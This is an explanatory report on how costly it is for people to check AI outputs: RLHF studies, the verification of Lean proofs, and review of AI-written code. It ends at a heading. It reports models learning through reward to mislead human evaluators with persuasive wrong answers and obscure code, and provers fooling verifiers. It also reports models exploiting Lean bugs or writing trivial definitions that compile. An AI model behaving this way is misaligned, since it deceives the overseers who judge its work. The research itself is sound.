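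The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. The last column shows the share of errors that people missed, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. With the first reward, people judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both times. For the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds on average instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Their miss rate still rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, so measuring time alone would have shown almost no harm.

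Wen and colleagues compared outputs from before and after training. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people gave up on reading them and relied on their own tests. Many wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a person had written. In one case, a program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program was easier to read and failed the judge's first test, but it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

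When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This is consistent with the prover-verifier game, where correctness is part of the reward. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without roles, in which the prover was rewarded only for a high score from the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. In each round the prover eventually learned to get high scores with wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally delayed the drop in accuracy, but in the pilot study people did not become significantly better at judging the results.

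### A dispute over the evidence

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an accidental product of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They had planned to build on the study, but noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, and then looked through the code.

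In the reading task, the code cut each story down to a few hundred tokens before the model saw it. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The model lacked the information to learn to be right, and the reward model could not tell whether it was right, so training could only make the model sound more persuasive.

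Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which had the full stories and could reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. When they ran the new model with the old cuts, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but the effect vanished in this second run even though the text was still missing, so the switch of model or the added reasoning must have played a part.

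The original team replied in an online version of the same critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who can't check a long article in the time they have. The second point has some merit, since a rater reading at an ordinary speed gets through perhaps a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But a rater can still search the passage for the relevant part, which the reward model couldn't do because it wasn't given the story.

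The critique leaves the programming result mostly intact. The experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the tests with people.

The measurements of people remain valid, and some models did become better at getting wrong work past checkers who were trying to catch it. It is now unclear how often ordinary training produces such models, since the clearest cases came from a setup that made honest improvement nearly impossible. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how large the effect is.

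### Readable answers and readable reasoning

Models that reason at length before they answer produce both their reasoning and a written solution, and a checker may need only the solution. Kirchner and colleagues recommend training the solution to be easy to check, without training the reasoning to be readable. Rewarding a model for readable reasoning might lower its accuracy. It might also teach the model to hide its intentions, which would make the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it.

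Zhu and colleagues found that the wrong answers of more accurate models tend to be harder to spot, which fits the idea of a legibility tax. But the judges were language models, and the models they judged differed in many ways besides accuracy, so this finding can't show that training a model to write more clearly would make it less accurate.

All versions of the prover-verifier game described here need problems with known answers, to train the verifier and to decide which solutions count as sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less relevant where such answers are hard or expensive to obtain, and they did not test whether training on school mathematics also makes solutions in other subjects easier to check. Even in mathematics, an answer key is a crude standard, because a solution can reach the right number through a false step.

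## Checking AI-written mathematical proofs

A formal proof removes the risk that a reader misses a false step. A person or a machine writes it in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel could do all the checking, mathematics would be the field where AI outputs take people the least effort to check.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, which presents an unreleased model's results on ten problems, most of them open for decades. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. OpenAI released the Lean files, so anyone could run the kernel on them, but four weeks later people were still arguing about whether one of the ten results was right.

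### What the kernel settles

A Lean file contains definitions of mathematical objects, statements of theorems about them, and proofs. Lean's kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, earlier results and a few basic assumptions called axioms. An author who hasn't finished a proof can write "sorry" in its place, and a reader can search for that word to find the gaps.

OpenAI's records list no such gaps in the main results, and only the three axioms that Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, normally relies on. OpenAI also set up the files so that Comparator, a separate program, can check them with a second kernel. This is useful because models can exploit bugs in Lean to produce proofs that seem to pass without a proper kernel check, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026).

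*AIProver* (2026) presents a system for translating proofs into Lean. The paper notes that Lean can confirm that a proof is valid and has no gaps, but a judge has to decide whether the Lean theorem means the same as the original, with the same definitions, no added assumptions and no dropped conditions.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a small example of the difference. Suppose a model is meant to state that 3/2 = 1.5 but doesn't specify what kind of number it is using. Lean may treat 3 and 2 as whole numbers, whose division rounds down. The statement then becomes 3/2 = 1, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

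### How much is left to read

In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much of OpenAI's release a person would still have to read. One is a strategy consultant and the other works at a management school in Tunis. They take no position on whether the mathematics is right.

OpenAI had put the proofs in ten large files and the statements, with the definitions they need, in twelve small ones. A person who trusts the kernel can skip the large files. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement file for the disputed result has 223 lines, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader. If the average line length is the same in the other statement files, all twelve total about 1,700 lines.

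But those twelve files also contain 218 definitions that the model wrote to support 38 theorem statements. The checker has to compare each of these private definitions with the standard meaning, because nobody has used it before, whereas many people have already read and used Mathlib's definitions. The amount of checking varies a lot between results. The file on spherical codes, which are arrangements of points on a sphere, has 60 private definitions, and the file on Ramsey numbers has three.

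The figure of 218 notions is a rough measure of the work. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that it counts an easy definition the same as a hard one. They also don't report how many of the notions Mathlib already defined and how many the model had to define.

### Why 223 lines need a specialist

The disputed result concerns Connes's rigidity conjecture. A group is a collection of symmetries, from which mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra. Connes conjectured that, for a certain class of groups, the algebra determines the group. OpenAI published a counterexample, an infinite family of different groups in that class that all have the same algebra.

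The Lean statement for this result has 22 private definitions. They cover the two conditions that put a group in the class, the algebra itself, and what it means for two algebras to be the same. If one of them is slightly wrong, the kernel has certified a different theorem. One of the conditions, property (T), concerns all the ways a group can act on certain spaces. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and the Lean version considers only spaces at the same level as the group. Kallel and El Louadi don't call this a mistake. To decide whether it matters, someone would need to know operator algebras, read Lean fluently and be willing to spend days on another organisation's claim, and few people meet all three requirements.

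Such slips can be very small. Experts worked slowly and carefully on Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, but one of its claims was still misstated. The claim is that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r. The number c was meant to be the same for every packing, but the project's version let it depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a number c".

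The argument over the Connes result began within a day of its release. A critic claimed to have traced the whole development and found that the constructed groups fail one of the two conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted this, and commentators found an apparent error in the critic's mathematics. The critique looked machine-written. Some people decided who was right by asking language models.

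Kallel and El Louadi seem to be wrong that nobody could resolve this dispute by reading the statement alone. By their own account, the Lean statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already confirmed that the groups in the Lean proof meet the condition, however odd their construction, because a step that applied a result to the wrong kind of group would have failed. The critic might still be right about the written manuscript, if it differs from the Lean version. The short statement file is therefore more decisive than they allow, which strengthens their main complaint that, when they wrote, they could find no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223 lines and reported what they mean.

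OpenAI's records describe the release as "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI system reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with an OpenAI result from May 2026, a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points at equal distances in the plane. On the day of that announcement, five mathematicians published a shortened version that they had checked themselves, and the field accepted the result within weeks. The comparison covers only two cases, from different areas of mathematics, so it can't show that human checking led to the quick acceptance. The five must have started reading before the announcement, and nobody has reported how long they took.

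### Proofs of the wrong statement

Other projects give some idea of how often a valid proof is attached to a wrong statement. The crudest failures are empty definitions. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers used a model to translate theorems into Lean. In one case, it defined "congruent number", a notion in number theory, simply as "True". The file compiled but contained nothing about congruent numbers. When the researchers strengthened the instructions against trivial definitions, the model wrote a correct definition for the same article but left out the theorem, and that file also compiled. For another article, the model translated only one direction of an equivalence.

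A subtler mistake is to include what the theorem should prove among its assumptions, which the kernel accepts. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes this happening during the building of a Lean library for economics. Errors in matching Lean statements to the papers were the most common problem in the project, and the library's developers call this step the key bottleneck. They built a page that shows the paper's statement beside the Lean one, along with a model's translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics. The model never sees the paper, so it can't copy the expected answer. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces a similar tool, LeanTrail, which checks whether a Lean project proves each of a paper's theorems and whether the statements match.

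The best counts come from projects whose members compared every statement with its source:

- For *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 research papers into Lean, and four experts compared 494 definitions and theorems with the originals. They judged 473 faithful. The other 21, about one per paper, were all in projects that compiled with no gaps.
- For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal and reviewed the results. AI models then searched the statements for errors and found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven more, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.
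- FormalConjectures, a public collection, held 3,604 Lean statements in October 2026, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to statements that didn't say what they should.

The *Annals* figure is the most informative about checking cost because it measures errors that got past review. People who knew the task wrote and reviewed these statements, yet 22% of the statements still contained mistakes. The experts who reviewed the statements for *Paper2Lean* may also have missed some mistakes, in which case the true number is higher than 21.

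### Whether a machine can compare the meanings

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can take over this comparison, even in principle. Before a program could compare a Lean statement with an informal question, someone would have to write the question in formal terms, and that version would need the same check. The checking can end only when a person judges that some formal text means what mathematicians mean.

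The argument is effective against a program that needs formal input on both sides and promises certainty. It is weaker against language models, which can read a Lean statement and a journal article side by side. They can be wrong, as people can, but they found the 11 mistakes that human reviewers had missed in the *Annals* statements. People then checked each finding and made the corrections. As in the DeepFact audits, a person can make the final decision without having to find every error alone.

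A model can also try to break a formal project instead of comparing texts. The Lean proof in *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) took some published results as given. The authors had an agent running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought possible, or to refute one of the published results. The agent failed to prove the stronger result but found two faulty inputs. One faithfully translated a mistake in the literature into Lean, and the other did not match its source. The authors then began replacing the published results with Lean proofs, which leaves fewer assumptions to check.

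OpenAI's "agent-reviewed" label may therefore be worth something, but nobody has published how many errors such a review would miss in these twelve files.

People can also do the comparison earlier. In the project behind *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), mathematicians reviewed each important statement as a separate stage and kept a written explanation next to the Lean text. If a shared statement needed correction, the coordinator reopened the reviews that depended on it.

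### Lean Atlas

OpenAI separated its statements from its proofs, but many Lean projects mix them across thousands of definitions and theorems. Lean Atlas, the tool that Yanahama and Sannai built, works out which of them could affect the meaning of a chosen theorem. It does this in four steps:

1. It maps the project, linking every definition and theorem to the others it uses. It leaves out Mathlib and Lean's standard library, which it treats as correct.
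2. It starts from the chosen theorem and follows the links.
3. It ignores links that come only from a theorem's proof, because the kernel has already checked the proof. It keeps links from a theorem's statement, and all links from a definition, since a change inside a definition can change what the theorem means.
4. It adds any axioms that the project introduced.

If the libraries and every item on the resulting list are correct, the theorem means what its authors intended. Yanahama and Sannai tried this on six projects. The table gives the range in the number of items behind the theorems they tested, before and after the selection.

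| Project | Theorems | Items before | Items left to check | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 8 | 213–315 | 1–2 | 99% |
| Carleson's theorem (Fourier series) | 9 | 885–1,963 | 5–105 | 96.2% |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 46–227 | 2–14 | 94.4% |
| PhysLib (physics) | 5 | 29–337 | 11–94 | 69.0% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 | 4–31 | 1–16 | 59.8% |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 5 | 9–45 | 8–22 | 27.3% |

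The reduction is large when most of the items are steps in proofs, and small when most are definitions, as in XMSS. A high percentage mostly means that there was a lot of proof to skip, so it is a poor guide to how much a person still has to read. For a theorem in the Carleson project, a person has to read 105 items even after a reduction of 88%, while for one in the XMSS project they have to read at most 22.

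For six of the eight theorems in the prime number project, only the theorem itself is left to check, because they use no project-specific definitions. This supports Kallel and El Louadi's advice to use library definitions wherever they exist. Lean Atlas would probably shorten the reading very little for OpenAI's release, because the twelve statement files already leave out the proofs.

The count also treats all items alike, although one may take a minute and another a day. Yanahama and Sannai acknowledge that they did not measure how long people take.

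The expert review in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) examined an AI-written Lean project that the kernel had already accepted. It found that the definitions were the weakest part of the project and that many of them were unnecessary. Each unnecessary definition would be one more thing for a person to check.

### Who has checked the ten proofs

Several people also checked the written manuscripts. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed these checks as of 27 August in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. They read 18 reports on individual chapters, one to three per chapter, but did not rework the ten proofs themselves. They found no confirmed substantive error in any main result.

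They warn against reading too much into the number. The 18 reports did not come from 18 independent reviewers, and the reviewers did not reproduce all ten proofs. Some worked through constants and individual steps, while others looked at the overall structure or the writing. One reviewer of the first chapter recalculated the main constant and got the same answer, but did not rederive every estimate. The chapter on Connes's conjecture had only one report, whose reviewer judged the main construction sound.

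The word "human" in the title also needs care, because the project accepted analyses led by an AI system if a person checked them and took responsibility. Sienicki and Sienicki leave a report unclassified when the archive doesn't show how much AI the reviewer used. They organised the project, contributed to the reports they assess, and used generative AI in writing the article.

In two chapters, the check ended without a clear verdict or with the wrong one. Two reviewers read the eighth chapter, on a conjecture in geometry. Neither found an error, but one asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki class this chapter as incompletely verified.

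In an early audit of the sixth chapter, on quantum games, the auditors reported that a condition was the wrong way round. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was reasonable for the garbled formula, but the extraction error had caused a false rejection, which the auditors withdrew after looking at the typeset page.

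Mathematicians have also tested some results by building on them, which takes no separate checking time. Two papers further developed the third chapter's method. A later paper claims a stronger version of the seventh chapter's theorem, on the difficulty of finding the nearest point in a grid, which would imply OpenAI's version if the definitions match. Another researcher, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, constructed a pair of groups that also refutes Connes's conjecture. If that proof holds, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's argument has a flaw, but the pair doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family.

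A favourable first reading can also be wrong. In an earlier OpenAI exercise called First Proof, one attempt initially looked likely to be correct, but OpenAI reassessed it after criticism from experts and others.

### More proofs than readers

The number of proofs has since grown much faster than the number of reports. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents spent 88 hours on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and Lean formalisation and checking took another 17 hours. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), written later that month, says that mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report, which included comparing the Lean statement with the claim. Two early follow-up papers took the construction as given and did not check the proof.

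The October release contained more than 700 manuscripts, some of which OpenAI later revised or withdrew. The ten August results received 18 reports in four weeks, but these left some steps unchecked. At the same rate per result, 700 manuscripts would need 1,260 reports.

Gusev and Bernal Neira set AI agents to work on optimisation, the researchers' own field, and on several areas of physical science. One run produced more notes within a day than the researchers could read in a week, and they estimate that fully reviewing the output from all the runs would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and the agents had proved some results in Lean.

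A Lean proof can also lead people to put off explaining a result. According to a September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow.

### Rewriting machine proofs for people

When mathematicians write up a machine's proof, they have to work out its ideas again. *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at the company Axiom Math. The company's system, AxiomProver, received a conjecture about prime numbers in ordinary language and returned a Lean statement with a complete proof of about 3,500 lines. More than 1,000 of those lines prove a consequence of a classical theorem that the paper only cites.

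The mathematicians wrote the paper without AI. They say they had to digest the code, reconstruct the ideas and decide which details a reader could do without, so the work was more than reformatting. In the decoupled game, a second model does the rewriting. This would spare people the work but leave them with an explanation that nobody has yet understood. AI output can also be far longer than 3,500 lines. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a result on the Riemann zeta function for which Anthropic's model wrote about 31 million tokens, or more than 20 million words, before mathematicians condensed the argument.

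Kallel and El Louadi point out that people who read a proof line by line notice in passing whether the statement being proved makes sense. A proof assistant's kernel makes that reading unnecessary, so the incidental check disappears.

In September, someone published a disproof of an open case of a problem in number theory, written mainly by GPT-6 Astra and using the model's own definitions. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) moved the argument into a Lean library he had already written by hand for the problem, with definitions meant to be easy to recognise. He proved the result under his definitions, so Lean's kernel checked much of the correspondence between the two sets of definitions. A reader who trusts Tan's definitions no longer needs to read the model's.

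Tan calls machine-written Lean "write-only" because the code is disorganised and its definitions are awkward for others to use. One definition in the GPT-6 Astra proof, for example, names a function that returns its input unchanged. Tan advocates hand-written Lean and is comparing one machine proof with his own work, so this is weak evidence about machine proofs in general. His project also caught mistakes in a published human proof. For example, the paper argued that 101 shares no factor with a certain larger number because 101 is prime, but this fails whenever the larger number is a multiple of 101.

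### Recorded hours

Mathematicians have mostly reported how long it takes to produce proofs. de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval*, report that one of them took about a month to formalise a classical theorem by hand. The group later used a language model to produce a Lean proof of a new result in under 72 hours. Extending that result step by step took about six weeks, roughly as long as they think a careful proof by hand would have taken. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) mentions a project in which one mathematician guided an AI system for ten days. These figures combine time spent guiding the model with time spent understanding its output, and none isolates the time spent comparing a Lean statement with its source.

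Only estimates exist for that comparison. Kallel and El Louadi, for example, estimate that reading 223 lines takes an afternoon and judging them takes days. They want developers to publish how many hours people spent reviewing statements and who the reviewers were. Yanahama and Sannai plan experiments that time mathematicians as they check formal statements. The 11 faulty *Annals* statements would make good test material because careful reviewers have already missed those errors.

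## Reviewing AI-written code

Most software has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so programmers check each other's work by reading it. A programmer edits a copy of the code and submits the edits as a pull request, a proposed change with a title and a description. Automatic tests run on the change. Another programmer, the reviewer, reads the changed lines, comments on them, and approves the change or asks for corrections. After approval, somebody merges the change into the shared code. If it causes trouble later, somebody can undo it with another change, called a revert.

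AI coding agents now submit pull requests, so their reviewers are checking AI outputs. Tests help, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Many of the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment passed every test the judges wrote.

GitHub, where many projects keep their code, stores the history of each pull request, so researchers have far more data on code review than on any other kind of checking. The history includes timestamps and comments, but not how long reviewers spent reading.

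### Four meanings of review cost

People who call a change cheap or expensive to review may mean any of four quantities:

- Elapsed time is how long the change took to get through review. Some studies count from the opening of the pull request, others from the first edit or the first human comment.
- Comments are the remarks that people, and increasingly machines, leave on the change.
- Rounds are the number of times the discussion passes between reviewer and author, or the number of times the author revises the change.
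- Reviewer minutes are the time a person spends reading the change and thinking about it.

Only reviewer minutes measure how much of a person's time checking takes. Elapsed time, comments and review rounds are easier to count, but they can give a very different impression of the work involved. Suppose a programmer opens a pull request at 9 a.m. on Monday. On Tuesday, a reviewer reads it for twelve minutes and leaves two comments. The programmer fixes both points, and the reviewer looks again for three minutes and approves the change at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. The review took 49 hours from opening to approval, with two comments and two rounds, but only 15 minutes of the reviewer's time.

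Suppose another programmer asks an agent for a change, reads the result on their own screen for 40 minutes, then opens a pull request and merges it a minute later. GitHub's history shows one minute between opening and merging, with no comments or review rounds, although this change got more than twice as much human attention.

### Studies that disagree

Findings from 2026 conflict on whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects, pull requests from agents merged several times faster than those from people and attracted less discussion, even per line of code.

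Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. When a person reviewed human-written code, a conversation had 1.76 comments on average. Conversations in which a person reviewed agent-written code had 11.8% more, or about one extra comment for every five conversations. Zhong and colleagues call these exchanges rounds, though they count comments.

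The agents wrote some of the extra comments. In about two-thirds of the conversations on agent-written code, the discussion continued after the reviewer's first turn, with the agent replying. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, then said it couldn't create pull requests. The reviewer wished it had mentioned this before offering.

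*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's internal records to compare pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Its findings differ from the open-source results on almost every measure.

| Measure | Agent-written code in open-source projects | AI-labelled code at one company |
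|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Merged several times faster (Agarwal and colleagues) | 22% longer from first edit to merging or closing |
| Comments | Less discussion (Agarwal and colleagues) | 9% more human comments |
| Rounds | 11.8% more comments per conversation (Zhong and colleagues) | No difference |
| Reviewer minutes | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The company figures compare changes of the same size by the same author, while the open-source ones compare agents' work with that of different people doing different tasks. The open-source results also depend on which agents are in the sample. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 pull requests that agents submitted to Python projects. Projects merged 90% of those from OpenAI's Codex but only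 38% of those from Devin, Cognition's agent. Codex supplied nearly two-thirds of the sample, so an average across all the agents mostly reflects Codex.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that some trends reverse when researchers make a different but equally reasonable choice. One such choice is whether to count the developer who instructed the agent as a reviewer. That developer didn't type the code, so their reading could be a real check, but they also chose the task and want the change merged, as an author does. Nobody besides this developer examined the change in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written ones were examined by nobody besides their author. Agents' work therefore gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on how researchers classify this developer.

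### Fast merges and missing reviews

A pull request may merge quickly because it was easy to review. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people mostly give agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and that narrowly scoped changes tend to merge more often. A reviewer can approve a corrected spelling or an updated version number in seconds. Time to merge also leaves out rejected changes, including those that took a reviewer an hour.

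A pull request may also merge quickly because nobody reviewed it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents in popular open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61.38% of them. Another 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and the remaining 16% or so showed some sign of a human reviewer.

The 61% figure seems to reflect which projects use agents more than how reviewers treat agents' code. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 28.92% of the agents' requests had no recorded review, against 34.52% of the people's. About 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's had recorded activity from a human reviewer.

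A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, either. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they can't tell whether someone read it silently. Before AI tools spread at the company in He and colleagues' study, people commented on about 39% of pull requests and approved roughly another 50% without comment. Duma and colleagues' rule would count 61% as having no human review, but the true share was 11%.

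An approval is weak evidence that somebody looked at the code, because the record is the same whether the reviewer read every line or clicked "approve" without opening the file.

People's comments on pull requests aren't always part of checking the code. Duma and colleagues found that, in those shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. The time people spend giving these instructions arguably belongs in the human cost of using an agent, but counting the comments as review overstates how closely anyone inspected the code. Bot comments can distort the count far more. They made up about half of all comments at He and colleagues' company, so the researchers removed them.

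Findings also differ on whether human review is shrinking. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. But they note that other researchers have seen individual reviewers comment less and approve more over time.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI use, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. The review rate was lowest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators",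 apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents to run, and it later fell below 30%, or to 40% when the analysis follows the same projects throughout.

Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every group in that study, and the rate for human-written changes fell to that of AI-written changes. Reviewers may have become less thorough, or the changes may have grown longer without needing more discussion, and the ratio of comments to lines can't distinguish between these explanations.

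### A company that doubled its output

A study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers work at a company that sells software to other businesses and gives them AI coding tools without spending limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

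The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Other things also changed over the same period, and He et al. conservatively estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46.

More people were also submitting code, so the company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The table shows where the extra work went. Its figures are approximate because they combine the company's growth in volume with the shares of pull requests that people reviewed.

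| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

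"Twice the load per reviewer" overstates how much human reviewing grew, because it includes changes that nobody reviewed. Without them, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before. Nearly all of the increase was in approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer, while the number of pull requests that reviewer commented on stayed at about three a month.

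The company's pull requests began merging faster again without reviewers getting any faster. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth took at least 66 hours from first edit to merge. This threshold then fell because the company had begun to send many changes through AI review and automatic approval, so fewer were waiting for a person. For changes on which a reviewer commented, the same threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume.

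### What flat merge and revert rates can show

Even so, the company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and reverts became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. These results may not be enough to conclude that reviewers were giving each change enough attention, or that the extra attention had never been necessary.

The merge rate is poor evidence for either conclusion, because it would be high and stable even if reviewers approved everything unread. It drifted from 91% to 85% while volume tripled, so about five times as many changes did not merge, and some of these took up a reviewer's time.

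The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after review. It is roughly the product of the share of changes that arrive with a serious fault, the share of those faults that reviewers miss, and the share of merged faulty changes that people revert. Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault, reviewers miss 30% of these faults, and people revert half of the faulty changes that get through. Reverts are then 1.5% of changes. If better tools halve the number of faulty changes but hurried reviewers miss 60% of the faults, reverts are still 1.5%. They also stay at 1.5% if the tools make no difference and reviewers miss 60%, but people revert only a quarter of the merged faulty changes and fix the rest with new changes.

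Bug fixes did become more common at the company. By April 2026, AI use was estimated to multiply a developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and total pull requests by 1.8. He and his colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that a developer who had merged an AI-labelled change was more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by about the same margin. This suggests that these developers were busier, not that they were cleaning up after the AI.

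The flat revert rate therefore makes it unlikely that there was a sudden rise in failures that people noticed and undid, but it can't show how much attention each change received. The company's reviewers may have spent the same total time on reviewing as before, which would mean over a third less time for each change that a person reviewed, or they may have kept the time per change the same and spent about 60% more time in total. Reading at the earlier pace would have taken longer still, because the median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The merge and revert rates are consistent with either possibility.

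Research on open-source projects has the same limitation. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged changes from agents with 2,275 from people and found that the agents' changes were about as likely or less likely to introduce bugs. Because all of these changes had been merged, the result reflects both the quality of the agents' code and how many problems reviewers caught.

### Changes that only an AI reviewed

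The number of changes without human review would matter less if AI reviewed code as well as people do. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human reviewers using the same public dataset as Duma and colleagues. The comparison covers pull requests on which reviewers commented without formally approving the change or requesting corrections.

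| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

Projects merged between 61% and 68% of the changes that both people and AI reviewers commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them. Their comparison can't establish this, because nobody assigned the reviewers at random. A project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, are likely to comment on changes they want and ignore those they consider unimportant or hopeless. An ignored change would then have only AI comments and be less likely to merge, however good the AI's review was.

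The share of changes still open is twice as high for those with only AI comments, which fits this explanation because it looks more like neglect than rejection. Excluding open changes narrows the gap in merge rates from 23 percentage points to about 20 (56% against 76%). Some "AI only" changes may also have had a human check, since the analysis starts from a table of comments and would miss anyone who approved without commenting.

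Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that noisy feedback led people to abandon changes. They searched the AI comments on the 98 closed pull requests for words linked to serious problems, such as crashes or security flaws. In 60% of these pull requests, under a third of the comments raised such a problem. However, they didn't search the AI comments on the 127 merged pull requests, so those comments may have been just as noisy.

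The low adoption rate of AI suggestions is better evidence that AI review creates work for people. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 56.5% of the specific code changes that human reviewers proposed and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers proposed. The AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, so about 73,000 went unused. People either had to read and reject each of these or left it unread, in which case it did nothing to check the code.

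### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

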